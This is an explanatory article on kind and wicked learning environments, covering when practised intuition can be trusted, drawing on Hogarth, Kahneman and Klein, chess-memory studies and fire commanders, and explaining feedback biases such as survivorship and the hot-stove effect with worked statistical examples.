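# Kind and wicked learning environments: when practised intuition can be trusted

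## What are kind and wicked learning environments?

In a kind learning environment, a person's experience accurately represents the cases they will later have to judge. In a wicked learning environment, feedback is missing, filtered or misleading, so experience gives a false picture of those cases. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms in his book *Educating Intuition* (2001). The distinction helps explain why years of practice make some people's quick judgments accurate, while other people become more confident without becoming more accurate.

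Hogarth's example was a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer retell the story, from the medical author Lewis Thomas, in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (2015). The physician was known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed that the appearance of the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues before making his forecasts, which always came true. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein point out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that he did not wash his hands, so he was carrying the infection from one mouth to the next. Thomas judged him "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary", the cook who passed typhoid to the households she worked for without falling ill herself.

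This man had plenty of experience, and he learned what happened to his patients. But he was making his belief come true with his own hands, so every new case strengthened it, and another ten years on the ward would only have made him more certain.

### Intuition, cues, validity and feedback

An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the cues that prompted it. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* (Hogarth, 2002) emphasises that people reach intuitive responses with little effort and little or no conscious deliberation. Neither definition implies that an intuition is right. Some definitions come closer to implying this. *When I Say….Intuition* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2025), a paper by medical educators, says that intuition draws on "experiential knowledge" and provides "an instant grasp of the situation". Defining the word this way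 partly assumes that the experience behind a quick judgment taught the judge something true. The typhoid physician's forecasts count as intuitions only under the first two definitions.

A cue is an observable feature of a situation, such as the state of a patient's tongue or a score on an aptitude test, that a judge can use to predict an outcome not yet known. An environment's validity is how strongly the available cues actually relate to the outcome. For a single cue, validity can be expressed as a correlation, which is 0 when the outcome does not tend to rise or fall with the cue and 1 when the two rise together in a perfect straight line.

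Validity is a property of the task, so it does not depend on the judge's skill. If infants who are developing an infection show early signs of it, those signs are present whether or not the nurse on duty has learned to recognise them. Kahneman and Klein require only that the cues could be specified in principle. The person using the cues may be unable to name them, just as a small child can tell dogs from cats without being able to say how. High validity also does not mean certainty. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity game because a skilled player can reliably find favourable bets, even though that player still loses many hands.

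Outcome feedback means learning what happened after making a judgment, not hearing that a colleague agrees with it. Hogarth (2003), in *Educar la intuición*, compares a weather forecaster with a physician in a busy emergency room. The forecaster soon learns whether it rained, and her forecast has no effect on the weather. The physician sees how a patient responds in the short run but seldom hears more after the patient goes home or to another department. Treatment based on the diagnosis also changes the patient, and so changes the evidence that might have shown the diagnosis to be wrong.

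Most working lives probably fall somewhere between kind and wicked. Hogarth texted 24 managers in five countries at random moments, four or five times a day, for four to ten working days. Each time, they described their latest decision and any feedback on it. They had received, or expected to receive, feedback on about 65% of their decisions. About 35% of that feedback took a week or longer to arrive, and closer analysis showed that much of it was uninformative. The managers were a convenience sample and the data were self-reported, and Hogarth said he could not tell how representative the figures were.

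### A sceptic and an admirer of experts

Kahneman and Klein came to the subject from opposite experiences. In 1955 Kahneman was serving in the psychological research unit of the Israel Defense Forces, where he assessed candidates for officer training from field tests, other observations and an interview. He felt strongly that he had come to know each candidate and was convinced he could predict how they would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he remained convinced. He named this the illusion of validity, meaning confidence in a judgment that persists even though the judgment is not accurate enough to justify it. He and Amos Tversky went on to build a research programme on errors of intuitive judgment. Their first study found such errors among trained statisticians, including two textbook authors.

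Studying the commanders of firefighting companies shaped Klein's thinking. The commanders usually came up with a single option, imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, and needed no other. He and his colleagues had expected them to narrow their analysis to two options. Klein became a leading member of the naturalistic decision making school, whose researchers study experts at work and tend to admire them.

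Kahneman and Klein began examining the question together expecting to disagree about much of it. Several years later they published their joint paper with the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree". By their own account, their remaining differences were more emotional than intellectual. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts get their comeuppance, while Klein enjoyed hearing about cases in which bureaucratic decision procedures fail. Their observations had never logically conflicted, because some professionals have impressive intuitions and others have poor ones, and each man had mostly studied one kind.

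Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for skilled intuition. The first is an environment of sufficiently high validity, meaning one with stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions. The second is an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Both conditions matter because skilled intuition, as they understand it, is the recognition of patterns stored in memory. A person needs an environment with patterns worth storing, and may store the wrong ones if the feedback is poor. Where both conditions hold, Kahneman and Klein expect people with enough talent to develop the skill eventually.

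The validity condition can be hard to check. For shares, Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information could predict a share's future, the price would already reflect it. This argument does not depend on how well traders perform. For long-range political forecasts, they cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found in 2005 that experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They infer that the task is impossible, and support this with a thought experiment. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, and nobody can say how. The thought experiment is persuasive about whole centuries, but the inference from the experts' failure is weaker, because experts would also fail if there were regularities they never got a proper chance to learn.

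The two conditions also leave a wide middle range open. When Sibony and Lovallo interviewed Kahneman and Klein for McKinsey's *Quarterly*, they asked about strategic decisions such as acquisitions and entry into new markets. Klein answered that none of these involves a high-validity environment, but that they have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was more worried about overconfidence, and said that he trusts intuition less than Klein does when a problem is unique or nearly so. They disagreed here, and their joint paper gives no threshold for "sufficient" validity to settle the question.

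### Three meanings of "wicked"

The terms "kind" and "wicked" have shifted in meaning since 2001, and writers often confuse the definitions. Hogarth's original definition concerned only feedback. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links outcomes directly to the appropriate judgments or actions. In a wicked one, it is poor, misleading or missing. In his 2002 restatement, Hogarth also required feedback to be timely, which makes a long delay a defect even if the feedback is otherwise good.

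In 2015 Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer redefined kind and wicked environments by comparing two settings, rather than by feedback. The learning setting is where a person gathers experience, and the target setting is where the person applies it. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. They sort the possibilities into six cases and illustrate each with a personnel manager who selects applicants by a test.

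In one example, a hiring manager has learned from experience how test scores relate to job performance. Then the local university lowers its admission standards, highly qualified graduates stop applying, and the manager does not notice. If all the manager's earlier feedback was accurate, plentiful and prompt, the learning environment was kind by the 2001 definition, but it is wicked by the 2015 definition because the current applicants differ from those the manager learned from.

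Kahneman and Klein use "wicked" more narrowly, for environments in which the regularities a person can observe are misleading, so that wrong intuitions are likely to develop. They treat low validity as a separate defect. On their account, a stock trader fails to acquire skill because there is almost nothing to learn, whereas the typhoid physician learned something false.

Popular accounts tend not to distinguish between the ways an environment can be wicked. The blog post *Kind and Wicked* (2024) describes wicked environments as having unclear rules and delayed or uncertain feedback, and as common in complex systems that involve people. It also notes, correctly, that a kind environment need not be easy. But its description is so broad that "wicked" nearly means "messy", and it hides a practical difference. Better feedback can help someone whose feedback is bad, but it can do little when the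 cues predict nothing. Planning theory uses "wicked problems" differently, to mean problems that no single solution can settle. edCircuit, an education website, gives social inequality as an example.

### Validity and feedback as separate questions

If "kind" and "wicked" describe only how closely people's experience matches the cases they have to judge, and validity describes only how well the cues predict the outcome, then a task can be good or bad on each independently.

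| | Faithful feedback | Unfaithful feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **High validity** | Chess: the position on the board holds reliable clues to good moves, and results are plain to both players | Hiring with a good test: scores predict performance, but the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done |
| **Low validity** | Stock-picking: prices show accurately how each pick fared, but public information hardly predicts them | The typhoid ward: an early look at the tongue reveals little, and the examination itself causes the illness it seems to detect |

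Chess is easy to classify as a kind environment. The rules never change, so what a player learned last year applies to next year's games, and a checkmate leaves no doubt about who won.

Stock-picking counts as a low-validity task with faithful feedback only for someone who keeps track of every pick. Market prices show how each pick turned out, and an ordinary investor's opinion does not change them. People in finance often get much worse feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback these professionals get from their failures in long-term judgment as delayed, sparse and ambiguous. An analyst who remembers the winners and forgets the rest has unfaithful feedback as well as a low-validity task.

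Hiring could go in either row, depending on the cue. In Hogarth and colleagues' example, the test does predict performance, but the manager observes only people who scored above the cut-off. Kahneman's assessments of officer candidates had negligible validity, so they belong in the bottom row. The table sorts tasks and the cues available for them, so a single profession may occupy several cells, which is part of what Kahneman and Klein mean by "fractionated expertise".

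The ward's placement is the least certain of the four. Typhoid does affect the tongue, and an old medical text on *typhoid fever*, reproduced on the website Henriette's Herbal, describes an almost black coat in unfavourable cases, but at an advanced stage. The same text warns against a positive diagnosis in the first week without unmistakable signs. So the tongue was probably a poor cue when the physician relied on it. Confirming this would require knowing what happened to patients with similar tongues whom he never touched.

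### Kind, and still too noisy

Under the 2015 definition, random error does not make an environment wicked, which is easy to miss if "kind" is read in its everyday sense. Hogarth and colleagues say this explicitly, and add that predictions can be worse in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones.

An invented example gives a sense of the sizes involved. One employer uses a test that correlates 0.2 with later performance, hires everybody who applies, and records how they all do. Another uses a test that correlates 0.7 but hires only applicants above a cut-off. Suppose that scores and performance together follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with correlation *r*. Pick two applicants at random. The probability that the one with the higher score is also the better worker is

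$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

which comes to about 56% for the first employer and 75% for the second. A coin would manage 50%.

The first employer's environment is kind because its records are a fair sample of the people it will have to judge. More records would only give it a more precise estimate of how weak its test is. The second employer sees results only for the people it hired, but it predicts far better, provided that the pattern among them continues below the cut-off. Its environment is wicked because it cannot check this from its own experience.

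In the 2015 scheme, an environment stays kind when a cue is only faintly related to the outcome, however noisy the relation, but becomes wicked when the cue is unrelated to it, as physical appearance is in the hiring example. The scheme therefore counts some cases of low validity as wickedness. Kahneman and Klein handle this case better because they separate the two. A manager who hired applicants regardless of their looks, kept reliable records and found that looks predicted nothing would have received accurate feedback about a useless cue, and could stop using it.

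## How does practice produce intuition that can be trusted?

Good cues and accurate feedback give a person something to learn. To explain how years of learning turn into a judgment that takes a second, Kahneman and Klein draw on Herbert Simon, a psychologist and economist, who wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

In Simon's account, a cue in the situation gives the person access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. A nurse looks at an infant who resembles others she has seen fall ill, and it occurs to her that this one is ill. Kahneman and Klein compare this to noticing that a friend looks tired. She doesn't go through a list of signs in either case.

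Practice builds up the store of patterns and makes using it automatic. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of learning to drive. A learner has to remember each instruction, such as checking the blind spot before changing lanes, and drives worse when thinking about other things. After thousands of hours, the same person does all of this without deliberation. Because their skill has become automatic, experts often struggle to describe what they do, and some teach badly.

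Recognition makes these judgments fast but not necessarily right, as the typhoid physician's case shows. To show that recognition can produce skill, researchers need people whose skill they can measure independently. Chess players are ideal because their ratings depend on whom they have beaten.

### What chess masters see

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud as they chose a move. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer. But they quickly found the promising ones, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad moves. De Groot also showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly.

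Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. The master correctly placed about 16 of the 24 to 26 pieces in middle-game positions, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. A better general memory would have helped the master with random boards too, so his advantage had to come from knowing the arrangements that occur in real games.

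In a further test with nine new positions, he recognised four within a second but recalled those only slightly better than the rest (83% of pieces against 79%), so he does not seem to have been remembering particular games. Chase and Simon proposed that he was recognising "chunks", familiar clusters of pieces that he could store as single items. Short-term memory holds only about five items, in masters as in everyone else, but five chunks of four or five pieces each add up to 20 pieces or more.

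Kahneman and Klein estimate that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, but this figure is uncertain. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) traces it to a computer simulation, from which Simon and a colleague extrapolated a range of 10,000 to 100,000. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that 2,500 might be enough if players can recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. To test this, researchers took real positions, mirrored them or shifted them by a few squares, and showed them to players. The players recalled the altered positions less well, which suggests that they store patterns together with their locations. This is evidence against Holding's low figure, but it does not establish how many patterns a master knows.

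The finding about random boards also needed correcting. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, and the one exception was Chase and Simon's own study. If skill made no difference and each group were equally likely to come out ahead, the probability of the strongest group winning at least 12 times would be

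$$P = \frac{13 + 1}{2^{13}} \approx 0.0017$$

The advantage on random boards is small. A player 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, recalls about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a real position. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect such a small effect reliably.

This correction supports the idea of chunks, because a player who knows thousands of small clusters of pieces will sometimes find one that has occurred by chance on a random board. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* points out that theories relying only on a master's grasp of the whole position cannot explain the advantage, because random placement destroys the position's overall structure.

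Chase and Simon's master was also out of practice. When Gobet and Simon tested other masters in their 1998 study, they found considerably larger chunks. They proposed that patterns a master frequently sees grow into "templates", which have slots for details that vary and links to suitable plans and moves.

Holding's more basic objection was that recalling a board is not the same as choosing a good move. In 1982 he and a colleague gave players semi-random positions. Stronger players recalled these no better than weaker ones but searched more effectively for the best move. Gobet and Simon reply that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine several moves ahead, which a memory test of the starting position cannot measure. This is a fair defence, but it also means the recall experiments are only indirect evidence about how masters choose moves.

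### How fireground commanders decide

Klein's work extended the idea of recognition from chess to emergencies. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' firefighting experience. The interviews covered 32 incidents, chosen because they were challenging or unusual. Each officer first described an incident from start to finish. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and asked about each decision, including what the officer had noticed and what other options there were.

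The researchers identified 156 decision points, where the officer could have taken more than one course of action. In 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. Officers identified more than one option in only 28 cases, and compared one option with another in 16 or 18 (the report gives both counts). Eight of the 18 came from a fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. Officers there usually consulted others on these decisions.

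Klein and colleagues called their account the recognition-primed decision model. As a procedure, it goes roughly like this:

1. The commander recognises the situation as an example of a familiar type. This brings to mind what to expect, which cues to watch and what people usually do.
2. If there is time and some reason for doubt, the commander imagines carrying out the usual action in this particular place.
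3. If the action seems likely to work, the commander orders it. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to modify it.
4. If modifying it does not help, the commander rejects it and considers the next most typical action in the same way.

One officer went through these steps in less than a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a road sign after jumping from an overpass. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but he imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second kind of strap for similar reasons and could not find a simple way to adapt it. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to secure themselves to ladders, which would fasten from behind, and ordered that.

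The belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it, but another crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists, an option that had never occurred to him. Considering options one at a time is fast, but a commander can only evaluate the ones that come to mind.

Recognition can also help an expert sense that something is wrong. In another incident, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and directed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water did not work as he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues attribute his decision to a mismatch between this fire and what he knew about how heat, sound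 and water normally go together in a house fire.

### What neonatal nurses noticed

Kahneman and Klein discuss nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. In 1993 Crandall and Getchell-Reiter reported a study of 22 of these nurses, who had an average of 13 years' experience.

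The researchers used cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods for drawing out knowledge that experts find hard to put into words. They asked the nurses in detail about particular infants rather than asking for general rules. The interviews produced a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so relying on knowledge of adults could have misled a nurse.

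Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital. They then created a programme to teach new nurses the early signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Kahneman and Klein say the programme spread widely through the profession. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, applied similar methods to necrotizing enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease in newborns, and also drew out knowledge that was missing from nursing textbooks. The approach is still in use, and Militello (2026) describes how it contributed to training in recognising sepsis.

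The teaching programme supports Simon's account, because the interviews turned at least part of the nurses' intuition into a set of signs that someone else could learn to look for. This would not have been possible if their intuition were a mysterious gift.

### How good is the evidence from the field?

The interviews show how experts think they reach their decisions, but they are weaker evidence that those decisions are good. Klein and colleagues wrote that they were interested in how the commanders decided, not in whether the decisions were right, and they did find some errors of judgment. Later researchers found the same style among military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations, which suggests that it is common. That doesn't show that it produces good decisions, because a bad commander could also act on the first option that comes to mind.

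The firefighter study has other limitations. Some fire departments chose which officers the researchers could interview. Eleven of the 32 incidents had happened more than three years earlier, so the officers may have remembered their decisions as simpler than they were. The researchers also had to infer some of the answers, and they did not formally measure whether different people would classify the decisions in the same way. However, they tried to avoid simply confirming their own expectations. They asked first about rules and deliberate comparison, and looked for another explanation only when the officer could not describe either. Five of the incidents had disappointing outcomes, so the study did not cover only successes.

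Relying on remembered incidents is a bigger problem for claims about accuracy. Suppose a nurse correctly suspected infection in 40 infants over several years. An interviewer could collect the same 40 stories from her whether she had raised the alarm over 50 infants or 500, and the stories would leave out the infected infants she never suspected. Checking the cues with nurses at another hospital does not solve this problem, because nurses can agree with each other and still be wrong. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the plan for the nursing research was to have experienced and novice nurses evaluate the validity of the resulting profile, which is again a matter of opinion. A direct test would record a nurse's judgment about every infant before the blood results arrived, then count false alarms and missed cases as well as successes.

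Field researchers also usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. Larrick and Feiler warn that someone can reason impressively without performing well. An astrologer, for example, may give consistent and eloquent explanations that have nothing to do with what happens. Larrick and Feiler therefore reserve the word "expertise" for knowledge that repeatedly leads to superior performance.

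Kahneman and Klein defend judging experts by reputation when colleagues can see the results. Firefighters know how much damage a fire did before the crew controlled it, and they may say it would have spread less under a different captain. This is much better than judging captains by their confidence. But the comparison is still rough, because no two fires are the same and colleagues have to imagine what the other captain would have achieved. Reputation also shows only who is better than whom. Researchers who compare experts with formulas set a stricter standard, which even the best nurse on a ward could fail to meet.

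Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment on skin disease that did measure accuracy directly. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004) showed doctors photographs of skin conditions, written lists of the visible signs, or the list followed by the photograph. The least experienced doctors, who were still in training, diagnosed more accurately if they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did best when they examined the photograph in their usual way, and were less accurate when they used the list, either alone or before the photograph. We would expect this from Simon's account, because the experienced doctors already knew where to look, and a complete list gave irrelevant signs the same prominence as important ones. The result supports the idea of skilled recognition, but it concerns diagnosis from pictures and doesn't show how accurate nurses or fire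 commanders are.

### Why repetition is not enough

Long experience does not guarantee a large store of useful patterns. Larrick and Feiler draw on the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who argued that people stop improving when their work no longer challenges them. A doctor could spend 10,000 hours on elementary cases and learn little after the first few hundred. Ericsson used the term "deliberate practice" for consciously working on a specific task that is unfamiliar but relevant to future challenges, such as learning the symptoms and treatment of a new disease.

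In Simon's terms, repeating familiar cases helps a person recognise known patterns faster, while deliberate practice adds new ones. The cases that teach new patterns do not all have to be real. Kahneman and Klein suggest that experienced fire commanders have learned from many fires they only imagined or talked about.

Researchers disagree about how much of the difference between performers comes from practice. Larrick and Feiler report that experts in chess, music and medicine have typically needed about ten years, or 10,000 hours, but some chess players have become grandmasters after only 3,000 hours. Kahneman and Klein also give talent a role. They point out that many dedicated players never become grandmasters, and that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov could see patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own.

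The 10,000-hour figure cannot settle this disagreement, because researchers arrived at it by finding experts and adding up their hours of practice. People who show early ability are more likely to continue, so the figure may describe how long a gifted person needs to become an expert. Measuring how much practice contributes would require data on people who practised just as much and remained mediocre.

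Even then, practice might not cause all the variation in performance that it accounts for statistically. That share is the square of the correlation between practice and performance, so a correlation of 0.5 would mean 25%. If talented people practise more because they enjoy their early success, some of that 25% would be due to talent.

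## How does experience teach the wrong lesson?

Someone can practise for years, remember every case and still learn something false if the cases they learn from differ systematically from the cases they later judge. Hogarth and colleagues designed their two-settings framework to show where such differences come from. They think of people as intuitive statisticians whose judgments mostly reflect the information in front of them, so when an intuition is wrong, they look for the cause in the information before the person's reasoning.

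### Six ways that experience can match or mismatch

In their hiring example, the manager's past applicants make up the learning setting, and the current applicants make up the target setting.

| Case | How the two settings compare | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| A | They match perfectly | Test scores predict performance exactly |
| B | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
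| C | The learning setting lacks some of the target cases | The firm never hires low scorers, so the manager never sees how they would perform |
| D | The target setting contains only some of the kinds of case in the learning setting | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager does not realise |
| E | They overlap only in part, for a systematic reason | New staff get excellent mentors, who raise their performance |
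| F | They have nothing in common | The manager goes by physical appearance, which has nothing to do with performance |

Cases A and B are kind, and the other four are wicked. Sometimes the judge's own actions create the mismatch. A manager who gives new staff special help changes the results, much as the typhoid physician did. In other cases the mismatch comes from outside events, as when the local university lowers its standards and the best applicants disappear.

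Change does not always make an environment wicked. Someone who has lived through several winters can predict the next one, because they have experienced the cycle of seasons.

### An interviewer with no skill

Missing cases and special treatment can together make a useless judge look good, as in this invented example. Of 1,000 applicants for a job, 600 could do it. An interviewer with no skill hires 100 of them, in effect at random, and 60 of those are capable. The firm then mentors all its new staff, which helps half of the other 40 succeed. At the end of the year, the interviewer counts 80 successes and 20 failures.

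| | Capable without help | Not capable without help |
|---|---|---|
| **Hired (100)** | 60 | 40, of whom mentoring rescues 20 |
| **Rejected (900)** | 540 | 360 |

The share of capable people is 60% in both rows, so her choices had no connection with ability. But she sees only the top row, and never hears about the 540 capable people she turned away, who work somewhere else. Even an interviewer who hired 100 incapable people would see 50 successes. Judges who decide on bail have a similar problem, because they cannot find out whether a defendant they jailed would have come back for trial.

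Whether these records mislead her depends on what she wants to know. 80% is a good estimate of how many of next year's hires will succeed, as long as the applicants and the mentoring stay the same, but it is a bad measure of whether she can pick good staff. Hogarth and colleagues make the related point that the same experience can support different inferences for different reference classes, meaning the groups to which people apply an inference.

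More years of hiring would not correct her mistake. Suppose she takes her success rate as an estimate of how many of her hires were capable without help. The average squared error of such an estimate after *n* cases is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where the bias is the systematic error and σ² is the variance of a single result. Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. In a kind environment the bias is zero, so enough cases will bring the estimate as close to the truth as anyone could want. Here the bias is 20 percentage points, however many people she hires.

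The random error in her estimate, measured as a standard error, is about 13 percentage points after 10 hires, 4 after 100 and 0.4 after 10,000. A careful interviewer would still think a true figure of 60% quite possible after 10 hires but would rule it out after 10,000, so the extra experience would only have made her more certain of the wrong number.

### How success sustains confidence

In *Confidence in Judgment*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) wanted to explain why people have great confidence in their judgment even though research had found that experts and laypeople alike often judge badly. They looked at tasks in which someone makes a judgment to choose an action, and later uses the outcome to evaluate the judgment. In these tasks, the action affects which outcomes the person sees.

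They built a formal model of the process, summarised in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). In the model, outcomes depend on the judge's actual skill and on several features of the task. One is the base rate, which in hiring is the share of all applicants who could do the job. Another is the selection ratio, the share of applicants the judge accepts. Outcomes also depend on treatment effects, the ways accepting someone changes how they turn out.

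A simplified equation shows how these features work in the hiring example:

$$S = p + t(1 - p)$$

Here *S* is the share of hires who succeed, *p* is the share who would have succeeded without help, and *t* is the share of the rest who succeed because of mentoring. For an interviewer with no skill, *p* is the base rate, so *S* = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, as before.

A high base rate makes any judge look better. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants had been capable, the unskilled interviewer would have hired about 10 of them. She would have seen 90 failures without mentoring, and might have started to doubt herself, but with mentoring she would still have seen 55 successes.

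A judge with some skill has a higher success rate when the selection ratio, the share of applicants hired, is lower. Suppose that another interviewer's ratings correlate 0.3 with ability, that ratings and ability together follow a normal distribution, and that 60% of applicants are capable. Her firm has no mentoring. If she hires the top half of her applicants, about 69% of them succeed. If she hires only the top tenth, about 79% succeed, even though she is no better at judging people.

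That 79% is almost the same as the 80% that the interviewer with no skill achieved with the help of mentoring. No one could tell from their success rates alone which of them could judge people.

Einhorn and Hogarth used a formal model to show that, under a wide range of conditions, ordinary learning from outcomes can make people overconfident in poor judgment and keep them that way. The model does not show how often this happens.

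The model also includes the frequency and importance of positive and negative feedback. Frequency matters because people may remember their successes as a count rather than a rate. *Behavioral Decision Theory* describes experiments with simulated opinion polls in which the psychologist William Estes found that participants remembered frequencies rather than probabilities. To work out a rate, a person must also pay attention to when the event did not happen. An interviewer who makes 100 hires a year, of whom 80 succeed, has 80 successes after one year and 1,600 after twenty, so her record feels much stronger even though her success rate is the same.

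### Survivors and censored results

The interviewer has no information about the people she rejects. Hogarth and colleagues use their framework to explain several other biases that arise when people experience only part of what happened.

Survivorship bias occurs when failures disappear from view. People who judge their chances of success in business by looking at existing companies will be too optimistic, because they don't see the companies that failed. Fund companies also drop funds that perform badly, so the past returns of the surviving funds overstate how well funds have performed overall.

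With selection bias, the missing cases may be available, but the observer does not look at them. For example, journalists who want to know what makes businesses succeed may study only successful ones. If bold strategies lead to both spectacular successes and bankruptcies, the journalists will find that successful companies were bold, and may recommend boldness to everybody.

Censoring hides how far a result would have gone beyond some limit. A manager notices when an employee fails to finish the assigned work, but usually does not find out how much more the employee could have done on a good day. Suppose an employee can finish four reports on Monday, six on Tuesday and eight on Wednesday, and the manager assigns six each day. The manager sees four, six and six, and concludes that the employee can manage about 5.3 reports a day, when the true average is six.

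### The hot-stove effect

People also limit their own experience by avoiding whatever has gone badly. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Denrell and March named this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. They show that people who repeat what has succeeded become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones.

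Suppose 100 managers each try a new process that works 60% of the time, and give it up only if it fails on the first attempt. About 40 will go back to the old process and never discover that they were unlucky. The other 60 may overrate the new process at first, but they will keep using it and find out how good it is. So people tend to correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even when people use a disappointing option less often instead of abandoning it.

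Fazio, Eiser and Shook observed this kind of learning in a computer game, described in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004). Their 88 student participants had to survive in a world containing only beans, which varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, and eating a bad one took away 10. Each of the 36 beans appeared three times, and students found out what a bean did only if they ate it.

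After the game, the students classified beans as good or bad. They were right about 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones, when guessing would have given 50%. While playing, they had gradually learned to avoid bad beans, but they ate no more of the good ones at the end than at the beginning.

Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether this happened simply because bad experiences are more memorable. The 208 students played for points, and a randomly chosen group saw what every bean would have done, including the ones they turned down. The gap between good and bad beans was large among students who saw only the results of the beans they accepted, and it disappeared among those who saw every result. If the gap had come from paying more attention to bad outcomes, both groups should have shown it.

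The extra feedback stopped students from erring more in one direction than the other, but it did not make them better overall at telling good beans from bad. Both groups also tended to classify beans they had not seen before as bad, so missing feedback does not explain all of their pessimism.

The same thing seems to happen when people decide whom to trust. In *Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010), participants watched short videos of people and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They underestimated how trustworthy these people were, even when accurate estimates earned them money. Participants who found out whether everyone was trustworthy were less cynical than those who found out only about the people they had chosen to trust.

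Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. The web page *Hot Stove Effect* describes research by Dittmar and Duchin, who found that managers who had experienced bankruptcy or other financial shocks at previous companies took on less debt and invested less. This could be the hot-stove effect, but the managers may also have learned something true about how companies fail. We can't call their caution a mistake without knowing how much debt was right for their companies.

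Avoiding the effect has a drawback. Denrell and March point out that people who learn more slowly, or remember less reliably, are more willing to retry an option that did badly through bad luck, but they also persist for longer with options that really are bad.

### When feedback arrives and confidence survives

Missing feedback cannot fully explain the illusion of validity that Kahneman noticed in himself when he was assessing officer candidates. JL's blog post *The illusion of validity* recounts that Kahneman's team regularly received feedback on how the soldiers actually performed. He kept his conviction even though the feedback showed that the team's predictions were failing. The statistics concerned candidates in general, and he was looking at a particular person.

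This is one man's recollection, and the statistics may have been incomplete. If the school admitted only candidates whom the team had rated highly, its results would have understated how well the ratings predicted performance across all candidates. But that would not have justified Kahneman's confidence, because he had no evidence that the ratings were better than the results suggested.

Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, rather than on how good it is. They give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate from university, who could read fluently at four. Most people guessing her grade average immediately think of one as impressive as her early reading, and the two seem to belong together. But early reading is only weakly related to university grades, so the best guess is much closer to the average student's.

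Information can also fit together because it is repetitive. Suppose an interviewer forms several impressions of an applicant, puts them on a common scale and averages them. The correlation between this average and later performance is

$$R = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)c}}$$

where *r* is the validity of each impression, *k* is the number of impressions and *c* is how strongly they correlate with one another. With three impressions that each have a validity of 0.2, *R* is about 0.35 if they are uncorrelated with one another. If they correlate 0.9, *R* is only about 0.21, which is hardly better than a single impression.

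An interviewer who finds an applicant warm, lively and self-assured may be seeing the same trait three times. The interviewer is likely to feel more certain when all these impressions agree, but impressions that nearly always agree add little information beyond the first. Kahneman and Klein warn that evidence that is redundant and flimsy tends to produce too much confidence, and that other people are then likely to believe the judgment more than they should.

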